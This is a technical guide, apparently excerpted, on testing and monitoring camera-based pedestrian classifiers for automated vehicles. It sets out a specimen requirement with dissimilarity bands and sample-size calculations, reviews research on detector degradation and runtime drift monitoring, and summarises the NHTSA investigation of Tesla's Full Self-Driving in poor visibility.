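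Because d then no longer measures unfamiliarity to the network under test, the manufacturer should also calculate the distance from its own training data. This second distance may add duties, such as extra testing, but should never loosen a limit.

### A specimen requirement

The following text combines these choices for the pedestrian classifier and the small ODD described earlier. All its values are illustrative.

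1. This requirement applies to the camera-based pedestrian classifier in every combination of light, rain and speed that the vehicle's ODD permits.

2. An encounter consists of the last 12 images that the production camera records before the vehicle reaches its stopping distance from a pedestrian, at the highest speed permitted in those conditions. The pedestrian must be within the camera's view in all 12. The classifier misses the pedestrian if it recognises them in fewer than six. The miss rate is the number of missed encounters divided by the number of encounters.

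3. The reference dataset is the common set of daylight road images published with this standard. Testers shall calculate the dissimilarity d between this dataset and each test set with the measure, feature network and settings that the standard prescribes. They shall use images from the standard reference camera, mounted beside the production camera.

4. Each test set shall come from a single cell of the ODD, and the test sets together shall cover every cell. Independent testers shall choose routes and times by the published sampling rule and identify pedestrians without using the classifier's output. Each set shall contain enough encounters to show with 95% confidence that the classifier meets the limit.

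5. The miss rate on each test set shall not exceed the limit for its dissimilarity band:

| Dissimilarity d | Greatest permitted miss rate |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 0.5% |
| at least 0.2 and below 0.5 | 2% |
| at least 0.5 and below 0.8 | 10% |

6. If a test set has a dissimilarity of 0.8 or more, the manufacturer shall exclude its cell from the ODD, and the system shall not operate in those conditions.

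7. The manufacturer shall estimate the share of pedestrian encounters in each cell for every country of sale and every season. The average miss rate, weighted by these shares, shall not exceed 1% in any country or season.

8. In each dissimilarity band, the radar shall miss no more than 0.2% of the pedestrians that the classifier misses. If the manufacturer can't show this, it shall recalculate the limits in clauses 5 and 7 from the vehicle's acceptance criterion.

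9. The manufacturer shall also calculate the dissimilarity between its own training data and each test set, using the production camera's images. Where this value is 0.5 or more, it shall either add training images from that cell or test the classifier on twice as many encounters there. This value shall not loosen any limit in clause 5.

10. The manufacturer shall repeat the tests after retraining the classifier, changing the camera or its image processing, or extending the ODD.

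## Verifying the requirement by test

The specimen requirement calls for 95% confidence that the classifier meets the limit on each test set. A classifier that misses no pedestrians in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. The test shows only that a miss rate above a certain level would probably have produced at least one miss. That level depends on how many independent pedestrians the test set contains, so testers have to plan the size of the set before they start recording.

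### The order of the work

Testers should take these steps in order:

1. Fix the dissimilarity measure and all its settings, the reference dataset, the bands, the limits, the sampling rule and the sample sizes, and file them with a date.
2. Record the test sets and annotate the pedestrians.
3. Calculate the dissimilarity d of each test set and assign the set to a band.
4. Run the classifier and count the missed encounters.
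5. Compare the count with the limit for that band, and report a pass, a fail or an undetermined result.

This order stops the results from influencing the limit. Otherwise, someone who had seen the miss rate could adjust the measure's settings to move a test set just over a band boundary and turn a fail into a pass.

Every band should have test sets with several kinds of shift. If every set in the middle band shows rain, a pass gives no information about how the classifier performs in a foreign city at the same dissimilarity. Testers can't know in advance which band a set will fall in, so they should first make pilot recordings and calculate d for them. Within one cell of the ODD, they can vary the town, the season and the type of road. If no permitted condition falls in a band, the manufacturer shouldn't claim that the classifier meets the limit for that band.

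*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) requires testers to collect test data independently of the development data. Holding back part of the development data is not enough, because the held-back images may show the same streets on the same afternoon as the rest. The framework also calls for edge cases that test the model's boundaries. For the small ODD, these would include rain just below 7.6 mm/h and roads just above 1 lux.

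Engineers can also search for difficult images. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose choosing a measure of data quality, such as coverage of combinations of conditions, and adding images until the test set reaches a target value. Engineers then check whether the classifier's score falls on the new images, and repeat the process with another measure. A falling score means the new images are useful test data because they expose weaknesses. In a case study of stop-sign recognition that started from a German traffic-sign dataset, performance fell on the extended set.

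This search is useful during development but unsuitable for the final test, because the sampling rule forbids choosing images by the classifier's output. The manufacturer should search first and fix what it finds, and independent testers can then record new sets.

### How many pedestrians a test needs

If the true miss rate is p, the probability that the classifier recognises all of n independent pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives

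n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The first column of results in the table comes from this formula. A classifier that misses one or two pedestrians can still pass, but only in a larger test.

| Limit on the miss rate | Pedestrians needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |

A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.25%, half the strictest limit, has only a 22% chance of passing the smallest test, which requires it to recognise all 598 pedestrians. Raising that chance to about 80% would take about 3,900 pedestrians, with up to 12 misses allowed. Testers have to choose between these plans beforehand. If the manufacturer may repeat a failed small test with 598 new pedestrians, a classifier exactly at the limit has an almost 10% chance of passing overall, up from 5% with a single attempt.

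These numbers assume independent pedestrians, but frames of the same pedestrian are not independent. Suppose a test uses ten frames of each pedestrian, and the classifier's errors in any two of those frames have a correlation of 0.8. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.8 = 8.2, so a per-frame limit of 0.5% needs about 4,900 frames instead of 598. The correction is approximate and requires an estimate of the correlation.

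Counting whole encounters, as the specimen requirement does, avoids the problem of correlation within each encounter, but pedestrians recorded on the same drive still share the same street, weather and light. With five pedestrians per drive and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the number of encounters required rises from 598 to about 840. Short recordings in many places therefore provide more evidence than long ones in a few.

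Testing several bands requires no further correction if the classifier must pass in all of them, because a classifier that exceeds the limit in one band has at most a 5% chance of passing the test in that band. A correction is necessary if the manufacturer may claim only the bands in which the classifier passed, because a classifier just over the limit in all three bands would then have about a 14% chance of at least one false pass. Dividing the 5% by three keeps this chance to at most 5% and raises the sample sizes required with no misses to 817, 203 and 39. The same correction is needed if the manufacturer plans to remove any failed cell from the ODD and sell the car for the rest.

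The small ODD has five permitted cells. If two fall in the strict band, two in the middle band and one in the loosest, the smallest possible test has 2 × 598 + 2 × 149 + 29 = 1,523 encounters. That is manageable, although finding pedestrians on wet or unlit roads may take a long time.

The radar clause takes far more data to verify. It allows the radar to miss at most 0.2% of the pedestrians that the classifier misses. Showing this takes at least 1,497 pedestrians that the classifier misses, even if the radar detects every one. A classifier that misses 0.5% of pedestrians would need about 300,000 encounters to produce that many misses, and a better classifier would need more. A manufacturer would probably have to use recordings from a large fleet, or design the car to rely less on radar.

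### Testing whether a limit still holds in new conditions

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, worked through a similar decision for false detections by systems that locate cars in lidar data. A false detection, such as a box where there is no car, could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. To reduce these errors, the system rejects uncertain detections before they reach the software that plans the vehicle's path.

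Each detector combined four separately trained networks. One measure of uncertainty rose when the networks' predicted boxes differed in position and size, and the other rose when their confidence scores for a car were low. The performance target limited the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames.

Patel and Jung selected the uncertainty threshold with an existing statistical method called Learn then Test:

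1. List the candidate thresholds from the strictest to the loosest.
2. Take recordings from one condition, such as clear weather, and test each candidate in turn. A candidate passes if the data show with 95% confidence that the share of wrong detections is within the limit.
3. Stop at the first candidate that fails, and choose the last one that passed.

The resulting guarantee covers only data like the recordings used for the selection. The applicability test therefore applies the same threshold to separate recordings from another condition, such as rain, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in those recordings. The target is applicable in the new condition if the whole interval is within the limit, and not applicable if the whole interval is above it. If the limit falls inside the interval, the result is "not determined".

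Where the target is applicable, a manufacturer can use the threshold, provided enough real cars still get past it. Where the target is not applicable, the manufacturer needs a new threshold, a narrower ODD or a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle. If the result is undetermined, it should record more data and treat the condition as unverified. A performance-dissimilarity test also needs an undetermined outcome, because a classifier that recognises all of 100 pedestrians in the strict band has neither passed nor failed.

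Patel and Jung's experiment used the KITTI and nuScenes datasets, each with its own detector. They transferred thresholds between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets. Before calculating any outcome, they fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, along with looser exploratory limits of 5% and 10%. They repeated each test on five random splits of the data.

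Counting every frame as independent made 168 of the 240 outcomes definite. At the 1% limit, the only transfer that failed on all five divisions was from nuScenes to KITTI, using a threshold based on box disagreement. At the 10% limit, thresholds chosen for near objects failed on far ones, and thresholds chosen in clear weather failed in rain, in both cases for at least one uncertainty measure and on at least four divisions. Thresholds transferred from far to near objects or from rain to clear weather met the 10% limit on all five divisions.

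Thresholds held up better under the stricter limit because they also rejected most of the correct detections. Transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A system that rejects nearly everything can meet any limit on wrong detections without reporting most cars to the planner. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, on missed objects, which is the error that the pedestrian requirement limits.

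Frames half a second apart in a nuScenes recording show much the same scene, so the two researchers repeated the analysis, treating each whole recording as one independent unit. Only 5 of the 240 outcomes were then definite, all of them passes at the 10% limit. Even with no wrong detections, a 1% limit requires at least 299 independent recordings to select a threshold and another 368 to test it. The second number is higher because the two-sided interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The validation data contained only 150 recordings from nuScenes and 45 from KITTI. The failures in rain and at long range are therefore plausible, but the data don't establish them at the stated confidence.

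The study also shows why a general quality score can't replace a test of the limit itself. One common score, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well the uncertainty values separate correct detections from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Transfer | Wrong detections before any threshold | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| near to far, KITTI | 34% to 76% | 0.915 to 0.845 |
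| clear to rain, nuScenes | 33% to 42% | 0.844 to 0.856 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 35% to 55% | 0.749 to 0.905 |

All three transfers had failures at the 10% limit, but the score fell only for distance. In rain there were more wrong detections, spread differently over the frames. Between the datasets, the uncertainty values shifted along the scale, so the old threshold let through too many errors even though the separation had improved.

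### How detectors degrade in practice

A planned test has to include the levels of fog, darkness or distance at which performance begins to fail, and three studies have looked for these levels. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, used software to add fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness to 100 images. They raised the intensity in steps of 2.5% and recorded the lowest intensity at which a detector's main result differed from its result on the original image. The detector's score is the average of these intensities, so higher is better.

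Over all seven conditions, Faster R-CNN scored 71.9%, YOLOv11s 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%. The condition affected the score as much as the detector did. YOLOv11s scored 90.5% for darkness, 61.1% for fog and 15.1% for snow.

Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN is dangerous beyond its fog score of 70%. That limit is too high to be safe, because 70% is an average and the detector had already failed on many images at lower intensities. The standard deviation between images was over 30% for two combinations of detector and condition. A limit based on the intensity at which the first few per cent of images fail would be safer. The intensity scale is also not tied to visibility in metres or rainfall in millimetres, so nobody can yet write such a limit into an ODD.

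In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined the distance at which detectors recognise a stop sign. They used the CARLA simulator to model a car approaching the sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). Five detectors had to reach an average confidence of 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road. The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 used more extreme weather and added obstacles and altered signs.

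Many scenarios in the first set caused no problems. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather conditions, but some failures happened in good weather. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign on a clear day, average confidence was still close to zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only within about 13.5 m. On a rainy night with the same ambulance, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 three metres later, and reached 0.75 only at about 12.5 m.

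The team also made two runs with a real car and a person partly blocking the sign. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was closer than its stopping distance of about 19 m. They agreed closely that there was no sign, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. At 10 mph, confidence was high from 28 m to 12 m, dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 m, and then recovered. A test that checked only the first successful detection would not have recorded that drop, which is another reason to evaluate a sequence of images.

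The main simulation results don't provide a miss rate, because they describe detectors' confidence in chosen scenarios with one type of object. The test was also too lenient in rain, because it used the dry-road stopping distance in every simulated scenario. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a human driver with a one-second reaction time would need 25.84 m to stop on dry asphalt and 50.72 m to stop from the same speed on wet asphalt.

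In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measure how far away a system can still detect an object reliably. They score each detection by multiplying the detector's confidence by the overlap between its box and the correct one. The perception characteristics distance is the greatest distance at which this score still exceeds a chosen value with at least a chosen probability. Because users can choose both thresholds, the study also reports an average over many combinations.

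The team drove towards a red saloon car and a pedestrian dummy on a test track in Virginia and recorded 1,231 images at distances of 4 to 250 m. Towers along the track produced artificial rain. The table gives the average distances in metres for the five object detectors.

| Detector | Target | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, street lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | car | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
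| Grounding DINO | car | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| DyHead | car | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| YOLOX | car | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| GLIP | car | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |
| Deformable DETR | pedestrian | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO | pedestrian | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| DyHead | pedestrian | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| YOLOX | pedestrian | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
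| GLIP | pedestrian | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 13.6 |

Deformable DETR had the longest range for the car on a clear day and the shortest on a rainy night, while the reverse was true of GLIP. Good results in an easy band therefore do not justify skipping the test in a harder one. Street lamps lengthened the range for the car in four of the five detectors but shortened it for the pedestrian in all five. A dissimilarity calculated from the whole image would put both targets in the same band, so testers should keep separate results for each class of object.

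The distances are better for comparing detectors than for estimating a miss rate. The detectors had no extra training on the track. All the pedestrian images show the same dummy, so under the earlier rule on independence they count as little more than one pedestrian. The dummy also wore a plastic poncho that made it easier to see. The main text gives the rainfall as 64 mm/h and the supplement gives 20 and 40 mm/h, but all three rates are far outside the small ODD.

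The images also illustrate a common sampling error. The pedestrian was on average 153 m away in the rainy daylight images but 108 m away in the clear ones. If testers had pooled all distances into one miss rate, rain would have seemed more harmful than it was.

### Simulated and altered images

A simulator can place a child behind a parked van in fog a thousand times without endangering anyone, and it can change the fog while keeping everything else the same. The differences between such a simulation and the road are usually called the *reality gap*. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) describes how this gap can spoil a test. A simulator that is easier than reality gives false confidence, and one with unrealistic faults gives false alarms.

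One review mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Most tried to reduce the gap, but only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as how closely both sensor data and driving behaviour matched. More realistic simulated images are therefore not enough to show that a simulated test and a road test would lead to the same verdict.

The weather effects in Pettersen and Zhu's experiment illustrate a false alarm. Adding 2.5% snow sharply reduced every detector's confidence, which then gradually recovered as the snow got heavier. Rain caused sudden drops at about 40% and 60%. All the detectors reacted at the same points, which suggests that the software had changed the images abruptly.

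Their darkness results may give false confidence. Darkening images hardly affected the detectors until the images were almost black, whereas the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested found far fewer people at night than by day. The training data differed, but darkened daylight photographs are also a poor substitute for real night images. Vassilev and colleagues note similar gaps in the CARLA simulator, which simplifies weather effects and doesn't blur images at speed.

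A network may give the same output for a real image and its simulated copy while using different parts of the scene. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to each image that would shift a network's output, and mapped where those changes fell. They compared 96 real street images with synthetic versions from ten image generators, using one steering network and two networks that mark the road or its lanes.

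Of the 2,880 comparisons, 426 ranked well for appearance and output but poorly for the match between the maps. For example, a steering network might rely on the lane markings in the real image and the edge of the sky in the synthetic one, so fog could affect its output differently in each. That count depends on the researchers' cut-offs, and two methods of drawing the maps agreed well for only one of the three networks. The study is therefore better evidence that matching outputs can be misleading than of how often this happens.

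Simulated images also cause a problem in a performance-dissimilarity test, because rendering adds dissimilarity. Suppose real images of light fog lie at d = 0.3, where the limit is 2%, but simulated images of the same fog lie at d = 0.55, where the limit is 10%, because their textures are too smooth. If the smooth images are also easier for the classifier, the manufacturer benefits from both the looser limit and the easier images.

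Testers can check how much dissimilarity the simulator itself introduces by simulating ordinary daylight scenes and calculating their dissimilarity from the reference data. If the result is 0.25 instead of almost zero, the simulator's own dissimilarity already spans the whole strict band before any fog is added. Subtracting 0.25 from later values won't correct them, because dissimilarities aren't generally additive. It is safer to determine the band from real images of the same condition.

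Simulated pedestrians shouldn't count towards the 598 unless the manufacturer has shown that miss rates in simulation agree with those in matched real encounters. Ten thousand images made from 50 pedestrian models provide little more independent evidence than 50 pedestrians. Simulation is more useful for finding the combinations of conditions that testers should record on the road.

### How verification goes wrong

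Annotation errors can make a classifier look better in the conditions where it performs worst. Suppose 100 pedestrians appear on dark roads and the classifier misses 15 of them. If the annotators overlook 10 of those 15, the measured miss rate is 5 out of 90, or 5.6%, which appears to be well within a 10% limit even though the true rate is 15%. The table lists this and other problems, each with a sign that an assessor can look for.

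| Problem | Sign |
|---|---|
| Annotators overlook the same pedestrians as the classifier | lidar or thermal images show people without annotations |
| Test images come from the same drives as the training images | the miss rate jumps on a newly recorded set with a similar d |
| Testers treat frames as independent | results vary between recordings by much more than the stated margin of error |
| Someone changes the measure or the bands after seeing the results | the settings in the final report differ from those in the dated plan |
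| The manufacturer repeats failed tests until one passes | the testers recorded more sets than they reported |
| A band contains only one kind of shift | a different shift at the same d has a very different miss rate |
| A test set mixes easy and hard conditions | the miss rate varies widely when testers divide the set by light or rain |
| Pedestrians are closer to the camera in one set than in another | the difference in miss rate shrinks when testers compare equal distances |
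| The system meets a limit on false detections by rejecting most detections | it keeps only a small share of the correct ones |
| The simulator adds dissimilarity of its own | simulated clear-weather images already lie far from the reference data |
| Weather software changes the images abruptly | unrelated detectors all fail at the same intensity |

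## Checking the requirement on the road

Before release, testers know which dissimilarity band each test set is in, but on the road, conditions change without notice. The car needs to detect within seconds if it is leaving the last band, because the specimen requirement doesn't allow it to operate beyond that band. The manufacturer needs to check, over weeks or months, whether the share of pedestrian encounters in each band still matches its estimate, because more encounters in the harder bands can make the camera exceed its overall limit.

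Neither can repeat the calculation from the test, because customers' cars don't carry the standard reference camera. But under the specimen requirement, the manufacturer must also calculate each test set's distance from its own training data using the production camera. Comparing these distances with those from the reference camera shows roughly which production-camera distances belong to which band. Where two bands overlap, the car should use the higher one, since the classifier may perform worse there.

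### Comparing a batch of recent images with the training data

SafeML, which researchers at the University of Hull and their partners introduced in 2020, compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data:

1. After training, store the distribution of the measured values for each class, such as pedestrians.
2. On the road, collect the images that the classifier assigns to that class until there are enough for a reliable comparison.
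3. Calculate the distance between the distribution of their values and the stored one.
4. Trust the classifier if the distance is below a threshold. Otherwise take another action, such as alerting the driver.

The distances use empirical distribution functions. For any value v, F(v) is the share of images whose measured value is at most v. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two functions:

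D = max over v of |F_train(v) − F_road(v)|.

Suppose 10% of the pedestrians in the training data have a brightness of 60 or less, compared with 65% of those in the recent images. The gap between the two cumulative distributions at 60 is 0.55, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest such gap, is at least 0.55. The Kuiper distance adds the largest gaps in the two directions, and the Wasserstein distance is the area between the cumulative curves. The Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling distances add up differences over the whole range, and Anderson–Darling also normalises them.

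Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, tried all five on nuImages, a driving dataset with 23 classes of object. They cut the annotated objects out of the street scenes and trained a network to classify them. Average accuracy on the test images was 91%. The barrier class was the clear exception, with 76% accuracy and unusually large distances from the training data, probably because it contains several kinds of barrier.

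The team concludes from plots that distance and accuracy are correlated, but gives no coefficient. The test images were a random half of the dataset's validation images, so the experiment compares easy and hard classes under much the same conditions and doesn't show that the distance would rise in fog. The method was still too slow for real-time use, and the team left the threshold for later work.

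In the experiment, annotators had already located every object. On the road, the batch would lack any pedestrian that the car's own detector misses.

### Window length and threshold

The window must be long enough to give a reliable distance, but a longer window takes more time to fill. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, choose the length by drawing batches of increasing size, some from inputs the classifier got right and some from inputs it got wrong. The difference between the two kinds of batch grows with batch size. They compare each batch's distance with a critical value that random variation alone would rarely exceed. A window is long enough when the distances for correctly classified batches fall below this value and those for misclassified batches fall above it.

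The procedure is repeated many times to count how often it succeeds, since a single draw could succeed by luck. On artificial driving records, this gave a window of 140 samples, compared with 120 from an older method that assumes a particular form of distribution.

Farhad and colleagues also replace SafeML's yes-or-no threshold with a score from 0 to 1. They make calibration batches with known proportions of good and bad inputs, measure each batch's distance from the training data, and fit a curve that converts distance into expected inaccuracy. A quadratic curve was sufficient for most of the distance measures. Distances below the calibration range score 0, and those above it score 1. A manufacturer could then act on a lower score near a school than on a motorway.

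The bad traffic-sign inputs were artificially corrupted images, so the curve, like AutoEval's regression, may not hold for other kinds of shift. The manufacturer of the car in the specimen requirement should recalibrate the curve on real recordings from each cell of the ODD.

### Re-estimating performance from neuron values

A distance tells the manufacturer that conditions have changed, but not what has happened to the miss rate. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, estimate the new performance without labelling any road images:

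1. Select some neurons in the network and divide the range of their possible values into bins.
2. In the car, count how often each neuron's value falls in each bin. Only these counts need to leave the car, which helps to protect privacy.
3. Find the smallest number of images to remove from the labelled test set so that, for every neuron and bin, the share of test images is within a small tolerance ε of the share on the road.
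4. Recalculate the classifier's performance on the images that remain.

Suppose a classifier missed 45 of the 9,000 daytime pedestrians in a test set and 80 of the 1,000 nighttime pedestrians, for an overall miss rate of 1.25%. If the counts from the road show that half the pedestrians now appear at night, the method removes about 8,000 of the daytime pedestrians from the test set. The classifier missed about 85 of the remaining 2,000, or 4.25%.

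This selection is easy for one neuron, but with many, removing an image to correct one neuron's histogram may make another's worse. The method therefore uses a solver for mixed integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems with yes-or-no decisions. In the trial, the solver handled 20 neurons and up to 20,000 removable images, usually in less than 15 minutes on a laptop. That is fast enough for a manufacturer to review a week of driving, but far too slow for use in a moving car.

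The trial used images of handwritten digits, 5,300 of which stood in for the road. Compared with these, the test set had too many sevens, eights and nines. After the removals, the mix of digits in the test set was usually closer to the mix in the stand-in images, although the solver had used only neuron values. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the performance estimate would improve too, but they don't report how close the estimate came to the true value.

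Despite the paper's title, this was mainly a label shift. Fog is harder to handle because it can push more than a share ε of the road images into a bin that contains no test images. No selection from the test set can then match the road images, so the solver finds no solution, and the manufacturer at least knows that it needs new test data.

### Judging single images

An out-of-distribution detector gives each image a score and rejects the image if it looks too unlike the training data. Developers often judge these detectors by general quality scores, which don't establish that the accepted images are safe to use. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, propose two requirements for the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs:

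- Every input that the detector accepts must lie inside the ODD.
- Every input that it accepts must lie where the network is certain of its answer. When the network is certain, its error rate must be below a set limit, ε_err.

The two conditions are independent, so engineers can check them separately. For the second, it may be enough to show that the network's error rate on accepted inputs is below ε_err, without showing that the detector's score is an accurate probability. Testers can do this by counting misses on accepted images, with the same sample sizes as before release.

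For the first condition, Cheng and colleagues suggest using all the data a fleet records over a long period, such as a year, including data from driving outside the ODD. A manufacturer can collect this data by first selling the sensors as part of a driver-assistance system, which owners use in all reasonable conditions. Because the network's own confidence may be too high, they suggest judging its certainty by making small random changes to an image and checking whether the output stays the same.

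Image-based detectors can't check some ODD limits. If an ODD covers only Munich, the detector probably can't distinguish Munich's streets from those of other German cities. The car has to check its location by satellite positioning and use the detector for conditions that affect the image, such as weather.

A detector that rejects every image meets both conditions, so a requirement must also state how much the detector should accept. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, introduced earlier for its example limits of 15% risk and 50% coverage, measures the trade-off between risk and coverage. It tests three networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German cities. For each class, the researchers calculated the mean and covariance of the network's outputs for correctly labelled training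 pixels. A new pixel's score is its Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class, which is the distance from the class mean adjusted for the spread of outputs in each direction. The detector rejects pixels with large distances.

Risk here is one minus the overlap between predicted and correct areas, so both false and missing labels increase it. The table gives the results for the network that did best outside Cityscapes.

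| Dataset | Recorded in | Risk before rejection | Coverage left at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | Germany | 19% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation | Karlsruhe | 25% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | south-east Germany | 31% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K | United States | 43% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K | Israel | 43% | 0.1% |

In Karlsruhe, the network met the risk limit by rejecting a few per cent of the pixels. On American streets, it had to reject nearly the whole image to meet the limit, and keeping half the pixels would have meant a risk of 28.6%. The score also became worse at separating correct from incorrect pixels. The area under its ROC curve fell from 0.88 on the Cityscapes validation images to 0.73 on the American ones and 0.69 on the Israeli ones. For one of the other networks, stricter rejection increased the risk on several datasets because it removed correct pixels first.

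*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* acknowledges that some of the decline comes from different camera positions and labelling rules. But the researchers adjusted the range of thresholds to each image, which a car couldn't do while driving, so performance on the road could be worse. The figures also combine 19 classes and don't show how many of the rejected pixels belonged to pedestrians. Because a pedestrian in a rejected area is still in the road, the rejection helps only if the car then drives more cautiously.

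### The distance travelled before an alarm

A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 10 seconds to fill a 300-frame window. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car travels 250 m in that time. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, it needs 75 m to stop, so it travels more than three times its stopping distance before the window contains only images of the new condition.

A window that moves forward with every frame can raise the alarm sooner. If the alarm goes off once 40% of the frames in the window are foggy, the delay is 4 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 100 m. Thinner fog would take longer to detect, and a threshold low enough to detect it quickly might also set off the alarm in a short tunnel.

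Shortening the window to Farhad's 140 samples reduces the time to 4.7 seconds and the distance to 117 m, but only if every frame is an independent sample. If the car gets only one independent sample a second, collecting 140 takes 140 seconds, and the car travels 3.5 km in that time.

An out-of-distribution detector can respond to the first foggy frame, but because it makes 108,000 decisions an hour, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 108 false alarms an hour. Waiting for six rejected frames in a row removes isolated errors and adds only 0.2 seconds, or 5 m of travel. It doesn't remove false alarms with a lasting cause, such as an unusual but harmless bridge.

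The car therefore needs a single-image detector for sudden changes. Batch comparisons are better for slow changes, such as dirt building up on the lens. They can also detect a change in the mix of conditions even when each image is familiar on its own, for example if the car starts being driven mostly at night.

### What the car can do after an alarm

Slowing down relies on the classifier still working at short range and on the car having a rough estimate of that range. If the classifier recognises pedestrians in fog only within 30 m, the car can travel at up to 54 km/h on a road where it brakes at 5 m/s². If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the limit is 43 km/h. Slowing down is of little use if the classifier can't recognise a pedestrian even at close range.

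Relying on other sensors assumes that the same conditions have not degraded them too, and the manufacturer has to check that assumption before release. A car with only cameras has no other type of sensor to rely on.

Handing control to the driver works only if the driver is attentive and has enough time to respond. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) explains that the driver is the fallback in driver assistance, whereas a highly automated system has to provide its own. If a driver takes 10 seconds to respond at 25 m/s, the car travels another 250 m in the conditions that caused the alarm. Some drivers may not respond at all. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes an October 2026 crash in California in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep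 with driver assistance on, although investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

To stop safely, the car must be able to find a suitable place and still perceive enough to reach it. A car that stops in its lane in fog depends on the next driver seeing it in time.

These responses can have different thresholds. Slowing down unnecessarily does little harm, so the car can slow down on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before it stops.

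### The US investigation of Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) recognises poor visibility in time. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, so the driver has to take over when they fail. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

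On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) narrows the suspected defect to the "degradation detection system", which should recognise when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021.

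The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to analyse six more incidents. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla began to develop an update in June 2024. From its own analysis, the company concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

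The nine crashes show that the alarm can come too late, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because drives on which it worked are not counted. The number of crashes may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that it could not consistently identify all relevant crashes because of limits in its data and labelling.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing evidence. It asked how long the system took, after an obstruction first appeared, to recognize it, issue an alert and disengage. It also asked for the detector's thresholds, its counts of correct and incorrect decisions, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. One question was about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

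Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The investigation appears to still be open in early December 2026, with no recall so far. Digital Trends described it as continuing after the October crash.

### After an update

The specimen requirement already calls for new tests when the manufacturer retrains the classifier or changes the camera. The monitoring system also needs attention, because the table assumes that a fixed, published feature network calculates the dissimilarities.

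| Change | Miss rates | Test-set bands | Distance from the maker's training data | Monitoring in the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained on the same data | measure again | keep | keep | rebuild any part that uses the classifier's neurons or outputs, and retest |
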